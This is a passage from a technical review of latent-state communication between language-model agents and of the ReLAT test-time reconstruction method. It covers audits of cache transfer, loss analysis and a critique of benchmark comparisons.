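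Cheng and colleagues tested whether $\tau$ lay within 2.8 points of zero, to show that any effect was small rather than just fail to detect one. They took this margin from LatentMAS's reported gain over text. $\tau$ fell within it in all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, including two with Qwen3-14B. The small advantage for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K was real but within the margin. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, they found no advantage but couldn't show that $\tau$ was within the margin. The margin is wide if LatentMAS's average gain is nearer 1.5 points, but four of the seven results would also fit within a 1.5-point margin.

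Their GSM8K questions came from the benchmark's training set, which the models may have memorised. When they repeated the Qwen3-8B experiment on 500 questions from the official test set, $\tau$ was −0.64, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the result. They didn't test programming or competition mathematics because those benchmarks had too few problems for their design. LatentMAS's largest reported gain over text for Qwen3-8B was on programming, so the cache might be more useful there.

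They also couldn't get LatentMAS to work with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for which Zou and colleagues report good results. In a trial run, all 100 outputs degenerated into repeated fragments. Even one latent step per agent made the model fail, apparently because rescaling shrank its hidden states about 83-fold.

### C2C and KVComm

The other two systems transmit less of the sender's state. C2C (Cache-to-Cache) connects two different models, using a trained network to convert the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use. Cheng and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the sender and Qwen3-8B as the receiver. KVComm passes on the cache from only selected layers, here 11 of Qwen3-8B's 36. They tested both systems on the task in which only the sender knows the pairings. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, in percent.

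| System | True | Mismatched | Answer-irrelevant | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 |
| KVComm | 31.6 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| C2C | 23.0 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 6.0 |

KVComm transmitted some of the facts. Its $\tau$ was positive in every run, but at about 9 points it was roughly a tenth of LatentMAS's. This result may overstate how well KVComm transmits facts, since Cheng and colleagues chose the layers using examples of the same task.

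They detected no transfer of the facts through C2C, as $\tau$ was +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 in the three runs. But every converted cache scored about 16 points higher than a zeroed cache, so comparing only true and zeroed caches would have suggested that C2C transmitted information.

The paragraph version of the task gave much the same result as the version with random strings, which might have been too unfamiliar for C2C's network because it learned from natural language. Cheng and colleagues tested only one pair of models and don't claim that C2C's published benchmark gains are false. Those gains could come from the general effect of a well-formed cache, or from a kind of information that this task doesn't measure.

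### A second audit

Zhang and Emu (2026) independently made a similar test of LatentMAS in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*. They compared the question's own cache with another question's cache and with no cache, which divides the overall effect into two parts:

$$\text{own} - \text{none} = (\text{other} - \text{none}) + (\text{own} - \text{other})$$

The last term corresponds to $\tau$. The table gives the results in percentage points.

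| Model and benchmark | Questions | Overall effect | Kept with another question's cache | Specific to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |

On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B gained 15 points from the cache, but more than half of this gain remained when the cache came from a different problem. The other 6.67 points are the best evidence in either audit that LatentMAS can pass on useful reasoning when both agents have the question. This evidence is thin because 6.67 points is only four of the 60 questions in a single run, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 12.50 points.

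A useful cache can also come from the receiver itself. Zhang and Emu had the receiver generate its own cache with the same amount of computation. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the sender's cache scored 2 points lower than the receiver's own, a difference indistinguishable from zero. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the sender's cache scored 10 points higher, with an interval from 2.5 to 20. It isn't clear why a separate sender would help there, since the two agents are copies of the same model.

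### Why the audits differ on GSM8K

Both audits found that, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the true cache and a mismatched one from another question each lowered accuracy compared with no cache, but the true cache lowered it less. In Cheng and colleagues' results, the true cache lowered accuracy by 1.60 points and the mismatched one by 3.12, a difference of 1.52 points. In Zhang and Emu's results, the drops were 1.00 and 6.17 points, a difference of 5.17. The audits differ mainly in how much harm the mismatched cache did.

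Sampling error probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Zhang and Emu used 100 questions and three runs, or 300 attempts, while Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions and five runs, or 2,500. With 100 questions, a five-point difference amounts to about five questions. Zhang and Emu's result for Qwen3-8B, where the right cache did 2.29 points worse than a wrong one, also looks like noise because its interval includes zero.

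Zhang and Emu also drew their questions from the test set, while the other audit used training questions. If Qwen3-4B had memorised some of those, its answers would have depended less on the cache, and $\tau$ would have been smaller. Cheng and colleagues ruled out memorisation reasonably well for Qwen3-8B but didn't repeat the test with the 4B model.

Differences in method could also matter. Zhang and Emu averaged results over four caches of similar length from other questions, while Cheng and colleagues gave each question one fixed replacement from its batch. Averaging reduces noise in the estimate but shouldn't bias it, whereas the length limit might. Zhang and Emu turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which it writes long chains of thought, and stopped it after 2,048 tokens. An answer cut off by the limit would count as wrong, so a cache that led the model to finish sooner could raise accuracy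 without improving its reasoning. If the right cache shortened the output more than a wrong one did, the accuracy gap between them would widen.

The better estimate for GSM8K is 1.52, because it comes from the larger sample. Neither audit establishes how large the effect is on harder problems, because Cheng and colleagues have no results for them and Zhang and Emu have few questions.

### When a wrong cache does harm

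The swaps partly show how much the original question protects against a bad latent state. On this task, having the facts in the prompt protected the receiver completely. In a further test, Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the correct pairings as text together with a mismatched cache, and it again got all 500 questions right in every run. The same kind of cache had reduced its accuracy to 11% when it couldn't see the pairings.

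But the task only required looking up a word, and the mismatched cache contained none of the strings in the question, so the receiver could easily tell which source was relevant. Similarly, a cache about nickels is clearly irrelevant to the bridge problem. A cache about the same bridge and truck, but with 16-pound boxes, would be much harder to dismiss. A $\tau$ near zero therefore shows that the right cache adds little compared with an irrelevant one, but a slightly wrong cache could still be harmful.

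Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *Beyond Final Accuracy*. They had agents solve each question independently, then gave one agent a message from another and let it revise its answer. The receiver still had the question, its own reasoning and its own answer. The table gives Qwen3-4B's results on MedQA, in percent, for cases where exactly one of the two agents was initially right. Each figure comes from 116 pairs of agents.

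| Message from the other agent | Kept a right answer when the sender was wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when the sender was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 | 6.9 |
| Final answer only | 80.2 | 38.8 |
| Full text | 42.2 | 80.2 |
| LatentMAS-style cache | 32.8 | 69.8 |
| LatentMAS-style cache, with step-by-step checking | 78.5 | 44.0 |

After receiving the cache of an agent that had answered the question incorrectly, the receiver kept its correct answer only a third of the time, even though it also had the question and a correct solution. Full text misled it almost as often, so the risk isn't specific to latent messages.

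In the last row, the receiver had different instructions, which were to test the other agent's claims against the problem, then check its own reasoning, and then decide. This is a comparison with the question, but the receiver does it internally and produces no measurement of the cache. The new instructions raised the share of right answers that the receiver kept from 32.8% to 78.5%. But the receiver also accepted fewer good corrections, so the average of the two columns rose only from 51.3% to 61.2%. With no message and the original instructions, that average was 52.6%.

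These figures exaggerate how often a bad cache would do harm in normal use, because they cover only questions on which the agents disagreed, where the model was probably unsure. Li and colleagues also adapted LatentMAS's cache to their own procedure instead of running the full system. The experiment shows that a bad latent state can make a receiver abandon a right answer, but not how often the state was bad because it had lost or altered a condition given in the question. A sender can get a medical question wrong because it lacks the medical knowledge, even if its cache preserves every symptom and test result.

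Yuan and colleagues anticipate the objection that the downstream model can always go back to the question. They reply that the question's presence "does not remove this problem". Since the model uses both the question and the latent state, its answer can look plausible even when the state has preserved only part of the question. Li and colleagues' results support the claim that this can happen. The lookup test shows that it doesn't always happen, and Yuan and colleagues do not estimate how often it does.

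Measuring that would require a changed-condition test, which none of these studies ran on a reasoning problem. The experimenters would give the solver a prompt with 15-pound boxes and a cache from the same bridge problem with 16-pound boxes, then count how often it answered 77, the correct answer for 16-pound boxes.

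## ReLAT: how it trains a model to rebuild the question

LatentMAS passes a cache from agent to agent without comparing it with the question. Yuan and colleagues propose ReLAT (Reconstruction-Guided Latent Reasoning At Test Time) to add that comparison. Before the model answers a question, ReLAT has it produce a latent state and rebuild the question from that state, then adjusts the model's weights to make the rebuilding more accurate. The paper first appeared in June 2026 as *Closing the Loop on Latent Reasoning via Test-Time Reconstruction*. Yuan and colleagues revised it in November and rephrased the title as a question.

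### Why the question serves as the reference

Yuan and colleagues argue that a latent state should be measured against the specific question being answered, because the state may lose that question's conditions. If the state represents the question, someone should be able to recover the question from it. If they can't, Yuan and colleagues conclude that the state has lost information the task needs, however confident the model may be. RCoT applies the same idea to written solutions.

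The conditions in a new question aren't labeled, so a program can't directly check whether a latent state contains them. But the question's text is always available, and using it requires neither labels nor the right answer. Yuan and colleagues therefore use how well the text can be recovered from the state as an observable proxy for fidelity.

RCoT reports a mismatch to the model in words. ReLAT expresses the mismatch as a number and changes the model's weights to reduce it.

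### Sixteen rounds per question

For each question, ReLAT works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and produces 16 latent vectors, one after another.
2. The same model, now without the question in front of it, predicts the question's tokens from those vectors.
3. A loss measures how badly it predicted them, and an optimiser changes a small set of temporary weights to reduce the loss.
4. After 16 rounds of steps 1 to 3, the model answers the original question with the changed weights.
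5. ReLAT resets the temporary weights before the next question.

This is a form of test-time training, which *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) defines as adapting a model to the current input by updating its parameters during inference. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the model's ordinary weights and $\phi$ for the temporary ones, ReLAT computes

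$$\phi^* \approx \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{ReLAT}}(Q;\theta,\phi), \qquad y = \mathrm{Generate}(M_{\theta,\phi^*},\,Q)$$

where $M_{\theta,\phi^*}$ is the adapted model and $y$ is its answer.

The temporary weights are low-rank adapters, a technique that Hu, Shen and colleagues, in *LoRA*, developed to make fine-tuning cheaper. They leave each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and add the product of two thin matrices:

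$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the adapter contains only 65,536. Removing $BA$ restores the original model exactly, so the training is easy to undo. In the standard setup, $B$ starts at zero, so the first round runs the unmodified model.

### Soft embeddings

Coconut feeds back the final hidden state as it is. ReLAT instead converts each step's output into a soft embedding, an average of all the token embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities:

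$$\alpha_j = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell_j/\tau), \qquad \hat e_j = \alpha_j^{\top} W_{\text{emb}}$$

Here $\ell_j$ contains the model's score for every token at latent step $j$, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ is the table of embeddings. A lower temperature $\tau$ gives the most likely tokens more weight in the average. Suppose the model gives "15" a probability of 0.7 and "16" a probability of 0.3. With $\tau = 1$, the soft embedding is 0.7 times the embedding of "15" plus 0.3 times that of "16". Lowering $\tau$ to 0.5 changes the weights to about 0.84 and 0.16, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.60 and 0.40.

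Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of average in *Soft Thinking*, without further training the models. They note that models with more than about 7 billion parameters typically use separate matrices for reading and scoring tokens, so a raw hidden state makes a poor input. LatentMAS handles this with its alignment matrix. A soft embedding avoids the problem because it always lies among the model's input embeddings. But the model has rarely, if ever, been trained on such averages. Zhang and colleagues warn that a long run of them can make it collapse into repetition, though ReLAT's runs have only 16 steps.

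A blend may also carry less information than it seems to. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly a million reasoning steps that QwQ-32B produced with soft embeddings on competition mathematics. The model's next prediction was almost the same as if it had received only the top token. If ReLAT's models behave like this, a blend of "15" and "16" works much like a plain "15", and 16 latent vectors hold little more than 16 words. But QwQ was not trained to read blends, and ReLAT's updates might teach a model to use the lower-weighted tokens.

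Before any updates, the vectors are presumably blends of the words that would begin the model's reply, such as "Okay" or "First", because they continue the text after the question. Nobody could rebuild the bridge problem from those words. A high loss in the first round may therefore mean only that the model hasn't restated the weight of a box yet. It doesn't show that the model has lost the weight, which it can still read in the question.

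In the published pseudocode, each latent step takes only the newest vector as input. Presumably the model also reads the question and the earlier vectors through its key-value cache, as it does when it writes text. The rebuilding step has to start without that cache, or the model could copy "15" from the question and the loss would be low whatever the vectors contained. In Yuan and colleagues' formulas, the rebuilding step receives only the latent vectors and the earlier words of the question, which meets this requirement.

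### Why the path has to be differentiable

To reduce the loss, the optimiser needs its gradient, which tells it how much the loss would change if each temporary weight changed slightly. The temporary weights affect the loss by two routes:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\phi} = \underbrace{\sum_{j}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat e_j}\,\frac{d\hat e_j}{d\phi}}_{\text{producing the vectors}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi}\right|_{\hat e\ \text{fixed}}}_{\text{reading the vectors}}$$

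If the model picked its top token at each latent step, the first term would vanish. Suppose an update raised the probability of "15" from 0.60 to 0.61 at the expense of "16". The top token would still be "15", so the next input would be the same embedding and the optimiser would get no signal that the change had helped. With a soft embedding, the same update moves the vector slightly towards "15", and the optimiser can calculate the effect on the loss. Wu and colleagues describe another differentiable substitute for picking a token, Gumbel-Softmax, which unlike ReLAT's method adds random noise to the scores before averaging.

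The second term creates a problem for using ReLAT as a check. The same temporary weights produce the vectors and read them, so the loss can fall without the latent state improving. The weights are trained on the same question 16 times and could simply learn its wording. In the extreme case, the model would rebuild the bridge problem from any vectors, including ones about Lana's nickels. In RCoT, by contrast, the model rebuilds the question from the solution alone and isn't trained on the text it has to recover.

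ReLAT's updates may be too small for the model to memorise the question. Yuan and colleagues use learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005, and their optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Sixteen steps therefore move a weight by about 0.0008 at most. Updates this small may also not change the latent state much. Yuan and colleagues don't report the loss before and after training, which would help to show how much effect the updates have. They also don't report feeding in another question's vectors, which would show whether the model reads the vectors or has memorised the question.

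They do include a comparison method that removes the latent state from the loss altogether. It trains the temporary weights on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{direct}}(\phi) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k\,\ln\frac{1}{P_\phi(q_k\mid q_1,\dots,q_{k-1})}$$

where $q_1,\dots,q_n$ are the tokens of the prompt that contains the question, $P_\phi$ is the probability that the model gives with its temporary weights, and $m_k$ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest. This method can only make the model better at predicting the question's text, so comparing its accuracy with ReLAT's gives some idea of what the latent vectors add.

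### What the loss measures

ReLAT's own loss has the same form, with the latent vectors $\mathcal{E}$ added:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReLAT}}(\phi) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k\,\ln\frac{1}{P_\phi(q_k\mid \mathcal{E},\,q_1,\dots,q_{k-1})}$$

This is a masked cross-entropy. The mask sets $m_k$ to 0 for padding and for the fixed wording of the prompt template, so only the question's tokens count toward the loss. The loss is zero when the model gives every question token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall.

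At each position, the formula gives the model the true earlier tokens $q_1,\dots,q_{k-1}$, so the model only has to predict the next one, whereas in RCoT it has to write out the whole question. After "can carry no more than 5,000", it can predict "pounds" without the latent state. If a question mentions the 15-pound boxes twice, the model can copy the second "15" from the first.

Research on autoencoders, which compress an input and then rebuild it, shows how this can go wrong. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues trained one to compress a sentence into a vector and rebuild it word by word. In most runs, the part that rebuilds the sentence learned to ignore the vector and predict each word from the ones before it. *Learning to Drop Out* (2022) explains that the vector becomes redundant when the earlier words already supply nearly all the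 available information about the next one.

As a remedy, Bowman and colleagues hid some or all of the earlier words from the network. The vector lowered the rebuilding loss on test sentences only from 100 to 99 when the network was given all the earlier words, but from 135 to 110 when it was given none.

ReLAT has some protection against the model ignoring the latent state. Bowman and colleagues' method penalised the vector for carrying information, which encouraged the model to ignore it, and ReLAT has no such penalty. Earlier words also can't reveal a number that the question hasn't mentioned yet, so the model can reliably predict the first "15" only from the latent state or from temporary weights that have memorised it. The loss includes the model's errors on such details, but adds them to its errors on the rest of the question.

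### A lower loss for the worse state

An invented example shows what the adding can do. Take a question of 60 tokens, one of which is the "15" for the weight of a box, and compare two latent states. With state A, the model gives 59 tokens a probability of 0.99 but gives "15" only 0.1. With state B, it gives every token 0.95. Using natural logarithms, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_A = -59\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.1 \approx 0.593 + 2.303 \approx 2.90$$

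$$\mathcal{L}_B = -60\ln 0.95 \approx 3.08$$

State A has the lower loss, although it has lost the condition that decides the answer. The other 0.9 of the probability might well go mostly to "16". State B would let the model rebuild the question without an error, but it gets a small penalty on every word. Averaging over the tokens wouldn't change which loss is lower, since both states are scored on the same 60 tokens.

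Longer questions make this worse. If the question had 200 tokens and the model's confidence on the other tokens stayed the same, state A would still have the lower loss even with a probability of just 0.0003 for "15".

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, 2026) studied the same weakness in perplexity, a standard measure that averages this kind of loss over a text and exponentiates the result. A confident but less accurate model can score better on perplexity than a hesitant but more accurate one. The researchers also had models copy strings of bits and compared a string of zeros with one that ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, the two average losses became closer, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed.

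One remedy would be to score the conditions separately from the rest of the text. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* They compared pairs of texts that differed in one or a few decisive words, such as "herself" and "himself" in a sentence about Katherine. Those words influenced the perplexity more than the others did, but never accounted for the whole difference between the texts. Changing even one word affects a model's predictions elsewhere, so a score for the whole text doesn't show which word was responsible.

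The calculation is a bigger problem for using the loss as a test than for using it in training. Training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. In state A, $1-p$ is 0.9 for "15" and 0.01 for each of the other tokens, so the next update would concentrate on the missing condition. ReLAT also never chooses between two states, so it wouldn't pick A over B. But the total loss would be misleading as a test, since a limit of 3 would accept A and reject B.

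The loss also does little to penalize invented conditions, which RCoT catches by comparing in both directions. Suppose the state contains a false rule that a truck may hold at most 50 boxes. As the model rebuilds the question, it is given the true earlier words at each step and has to predict only the next one. The false rule raises the loss only where it lowers the probability of a true word, and it may do that for very few words.

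### The answer doesn't use the tested state

ReLAT's final step, $\mathrm{Generate}(M_{\theta,\phi^*},Q)$, receives only the question, whereas the downstream computation in open-loop latent conditioning receives both the question and the latent state. The model produces 256 latent vectors over 16 rounds, but ReLAT discards them all before the answer begins, so the model answers without the latent state that ReLAT tested.

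When it answers, the slightly altered model writes an ordinary chain of thought instead of using a latent state of this kind. For the AIME problems, Yuan and colleagues tell it to reason step by step and allow up to 20,000 tokens. ReLAT doesn't compare this chain of thought with the question.

ReLAT contains a closed loop in the control engineers' sense. In each round, a measured mismatch between state and question changes the weights, and the changed weights produce the next state. The mismatch also affects the answer, but only through the weights. These weight changes may well improve the answer, but ReLAT no longer measures the mismatch while the model is producing it.

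ReLAT also never computes a latent state with the weights the model uses to answer. Each round measures the latent state before updating the weights, so the loss in round 16 comes from weights that have had 15 updates, while the model answers with weights that have had 16.

ReLAT also has no threshold for accepting a latent state. It runs 16 updates for every question, even if the first state was nearly perfect, and then answers even if the last state is still poor. Yuan and colleagues write that reconstruction provides an anchor for "filtering and correcting invalid latent states", but their algorithm does not filter out any states.

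The paper's worked example makes this even less clear. The problem is to find the smallest positive phase shift of a sine curve, and both the unmodified model and ReLAT reach the correct answer, $\pi$. ReLAT's reasoning is shorter, and the printed trace includes a remark that the gradient "confirms no loss of information", so the search can end. But there is no gradient while the model writes its answer, because training is over by then and the algorithm has no step that passes the loss to the model.

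ReLAT could still improve answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, train a model on the text of its inputs, much as the direct comparison method does, and explain why this might help it answer. Their argument carries over to ReLAT. For one small update with step size $\eta$, and with $y$ now standing for the correct answer,

$$\log P_{\phi'}(y\mid Q) \approx \log P_{\phi}(y\mid Q) - \eta\,\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReLAT}}\cdot\nabla_\phi\log P_{\phi}(y\mid Q)$$

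Training a model to rebuild the question makes the correct answer more likely if the weight changes that help it rebuild the question also tend to help it answer. Hu and colleagues tested this for their own loss on Llama 3.1 8B, using 400 batches of 50 questions from specialised fields. The two directions of weight change agreed in 98.75% of the batches. This only loosely supports ReLAT, because ReLAT updates on one question at a time and sends the loss through latent vectors. Yuan and colleagues don't report the equivalent figure for their own loss.

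This explanation does not require the latent state to be faithful. The update could help by making the model attend more closely to the question's wording or by shifting its style of reasoning. A gain in accuracy would be evidence that the training helps, but not that the latent state had lost a condition and ReLAT restored it.

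## ReLAT: what its results show

Yuan and colleagues tested ReLAT on three Qwen3 models and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason using outputs from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The five benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MedQA, MBPP+ and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. They compared ReLAT with a single unmodified model, with agents that exchange text, and with LatentMAS. The table gives accuracy in percent.

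| Model and benchmark | Single model | Text agents | LatentMAS | ReLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 53.0 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP+ | 64.8 | 69.5 | 74.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 39.9 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, average of all five | 46.8 | 53.1 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
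| Qwen3-14B, average of all five | 60.3 | 65.6 | 67.7 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B, average of all five | 40.9 | 43.3 | 34.8 | 47.7 |

ReLAT had the highest score in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. LatentMAS was slightly ahead on MedQA with the two larger Qwen3 models, and the text agents were ahead on MBPP+ with the DeepSeek model.

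With the DeepSeek model, ReLAT scored ten points above the single model on AIME 2024, while LatentMAS scored well below it. Bad latent states may have misled the later agents in LatentMAS, or LatentMAS may not work properly with that model. In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with Qwen3-8B. LatentMAS averaged 64.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks, but 81.5% when they removed the matrix that converts hidden states into inputs. For the DeepSeek model, it is therefore fairer to compare ReLAT with the single model than with LatentMAS.

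### Rebuilding the question without the latent state

The most informative control is the direct comparison method, which trains on the question's text without latent vectors but uses the same adapters, optimiser and number of updates as ReLAT.

Yuan and colleagues also tried two other test-time training methods. COME cautiously reduces the uncertainty of the model's predictions. QTTT adapts the model to the input text by updating the matrices that produce its attention queries. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B in percent, with a dash where they report no score.

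| Benchmark | No training | Question text only | COME | QTTT | ReLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |
| MedQA | 53.0 | 67.2 | – | – | 74.0 |
| MBPP+ | 64.8 | – | 75.0 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.9 | 40.4 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 48.0 |

ReLAT beat the text-only control with both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on all three benchmarks where the two methods were compared. With Qwen3-4B, it led by 13.4 points on AIME 2025, 11.1 on MedQA and 10.6 on GPQA-Diamond. The AIME lead for Qwen3-8B is only four problems, but six results in the same direction are fairly good evidence that the latent vectors contribute something. Training on the question's wording doesn't seem to explain the whole gain.

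This still doesn't show that the vectors preserve the question's conditions better after training. ReLAT's loss also changes how the model computes its first 16 steps after the question, where its written answer would normally begin. That could alter the style or length of its reasoning in ways that the control doesn't. Training the model to rebuild an unrelated question from its latent vectors could separate these explanations. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain couldn't come from preserving the original question better.

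The comparison with COME tests whether ReLAT works only by making the model more confident, and the comparison with QTTT tests whether any adaptation to the prompt would work as well. On AIME 2025, ReLAT solved three more problems than COME and four more than QTTT. On each of the other two benchmarks, it solved about two more questions than QTTT. These results do little to rule out a general benefit from test-time training, especially on MBPP+, where ReLAT gained 11.9 points and COME gained 10.2 without comparing anything with the question.

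### Five problems out of 30

On AIME 2024, ReLAT's 16.6-point lead over LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B corresponds to 22 correct answers against 17. If we treat the problems as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of LatentMAS's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.567\times(1-0.567)}{30}} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores like these, it would be about 12 points.

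Both methods attempted the same problems, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. In the best case for ReLAT, it solved all 17 problems that LatentMAS solved and five more. If the methods were equally good, five disagreements would all favour the same method with probability $2\times(1/2)^5$, or about 6%. The evidence would be weaker if LatentMAS solved any problems that ReLAT missed.

Scores on such a small benchmark also vary from run to run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that accuracy on AIME 2024 could vary by up to 15 points. ReLAT avoids random sampling in its final answer by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. But *Projected Distillation* (2026) repeated evaluations with identical prompts and found that even greedy runs can vary slightly.

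The headline score also depends on the learning rate. Yuan and colleagues tried four values with Qwen3-8B:

| Learning rate | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 63.3 | 60.0 |
| 0.00002 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| 0.00005 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| 0.0001 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

The ReLAT paper suggests that the highest learning rate distorts the model's internal representations. The 73.3% in the main results is the best of the four scores, and the paper doesn't mention a separate set of problems for choosing the rate. If the choice was based on AIME 2024 scores, the result is probably too high. If three learning rates work equally well and chance moves each score by about 5 points, the best of the three will be about 4 points too high on average.

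The AIME 2024 score averages 65.6% across the three lower rates, which span the range used for the main results. That is still nine points above LatentMAS, so choosing the best rate doesn't explain the whole lead. The AIME 2025 result looks more stable, since all three rates scored between 60.0% and 63.3%.

The AIME results are also more convincing together than individually. ReLAT beat the single model with all four models in both years, with 147 correct answers out of 240 against 114. Every model attempted the same 60 problems, so these aren't 240 independent trials, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent lead. The bigger concern is whether the two sets of scores come from comparable runs.

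### How good is the unmodified model?

Yuan and colleagues probably copied all 30 comparison scores for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B from Zou and colleagues, who published identical scores for LatentMAS and its baselines. Yuan and colleagues write that every method used the same prompts and decoding settings, but Zou and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6 and reported averages over three runs, while ReLAT used greedy decoding. Some of ReLAT's lead could therefore come from differences in setup.

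The comparison also leaves out Zou and colleagues' hierarchical version of LatentMAS, in which specialised agents work separately and a summariser combines their results. With Qwen3-14B, this version scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, above ReLAT's 70.0%, and matched ReLAT's 66.7% on AIME 2025.

The single-model scores are also far below those Qwen's developers published. The table compares the ReLAT paper's scores for Qwen3-8B with those in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which gives scores with thinking mode on and off. All scores are in percent.

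| Benchmark | Published, non-thinking | Single model in the ReLAT paper | ReLAT | Published, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.1 | 50.0 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.9 | 46.7 | 63.3 | 67.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.3 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 62.0 |

ReLAT scores below the published thinking-mode score on all three benchmarks, and the same is true with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. So ReLAT hasn't improved these models beyond what they can already do when given more tokens to think.

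The most likely reason for the gap is the limit on answer length. The developers allowed 38,912 tokens on AIME and averaged scores over 64 attempts per problem, while ReLAT and its baselines had 20,000 tokens. In Zou and colleagues' runs, the single Qwen3-8B model averaged 14,692 tokens on AIME 2025. With an average that close to the limit, the model probably ran out of tokens on many problems before answering.

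The unmodified Qwen3-8B also scored higher on GPQA-Diamond with higher token limits. It scored 39.9% with a limit of 8,192 tokens in Zou and colleagues' tests, 44.9% with 10,000 in Yang and colleagues' tests, and 62.0% with 32,768 in its developers' tests. Other settings differed too, but the trend is consistent with the short limits having lowered the model's scores.

ReLAT could therefore raise accuracy by making the model's reasoning shorter. It used 10,280 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, 30% fewer than the single model in Zou and colleagues' runs. A model that stops repeating itself and finishes within the limit will get more answers right, whether or not its latent states have improved. The use of greedy decoding makes this explanation more plausible, because the Qwen team warns on Qwen3-8B's model card that greedy decoding in thinking mode can cause endless repetition. Counting the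 unfinished answers, or repeating the experiment with a limit of 38,912 tokens, would test this explanation.

Yang and colleagues reran the single models with higher token limits than ReLAT had. The limit was 8,192 tokens instead of 4,192 for MedQA and MBPP+, and 10,000 instead of 8,192 for GPQA-Diamond. The table compares their results, in percent, with those in the ReLAT paper.

| Benchmark and model | Single model, ReLAT paper | Single model, Yang and colleagues | ReLAT |
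|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 4B | 47.7 | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| MedQA, 8B | 53.0 | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| MedQA, 14B | 64.7 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| MBPP+, 4B | 63.5 | 74.1 | 79.9 |
| MBPP+, 8B | 64.8 | 75.4 | 76.7 |
| MBPP+, 14B | 68.5 | 75.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4B | 36.3 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | 39.9 | 44.9 | 48.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 14B | 48.5 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

ReLAT's average lead falls from 13.6 points over the original single-model scores to 2.4 points over the new ones. On MedQA the lead disappears, because the unmodified models match ReLAT's accuracy with a longer limit and no test-time training.

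This comparison isn't fully matched either. The longer limits favour the single models, and the MedQA questions may differ, since ReLAT's 67.8% isn't a whole number of correct answers out of Yang and colleagues' 300. ReLAT's leads of 5.8 and 7.6 points on MBPP+ with the smallest and largest models also look too big to dismiss, particularly as ReLAT had the shorter limit.

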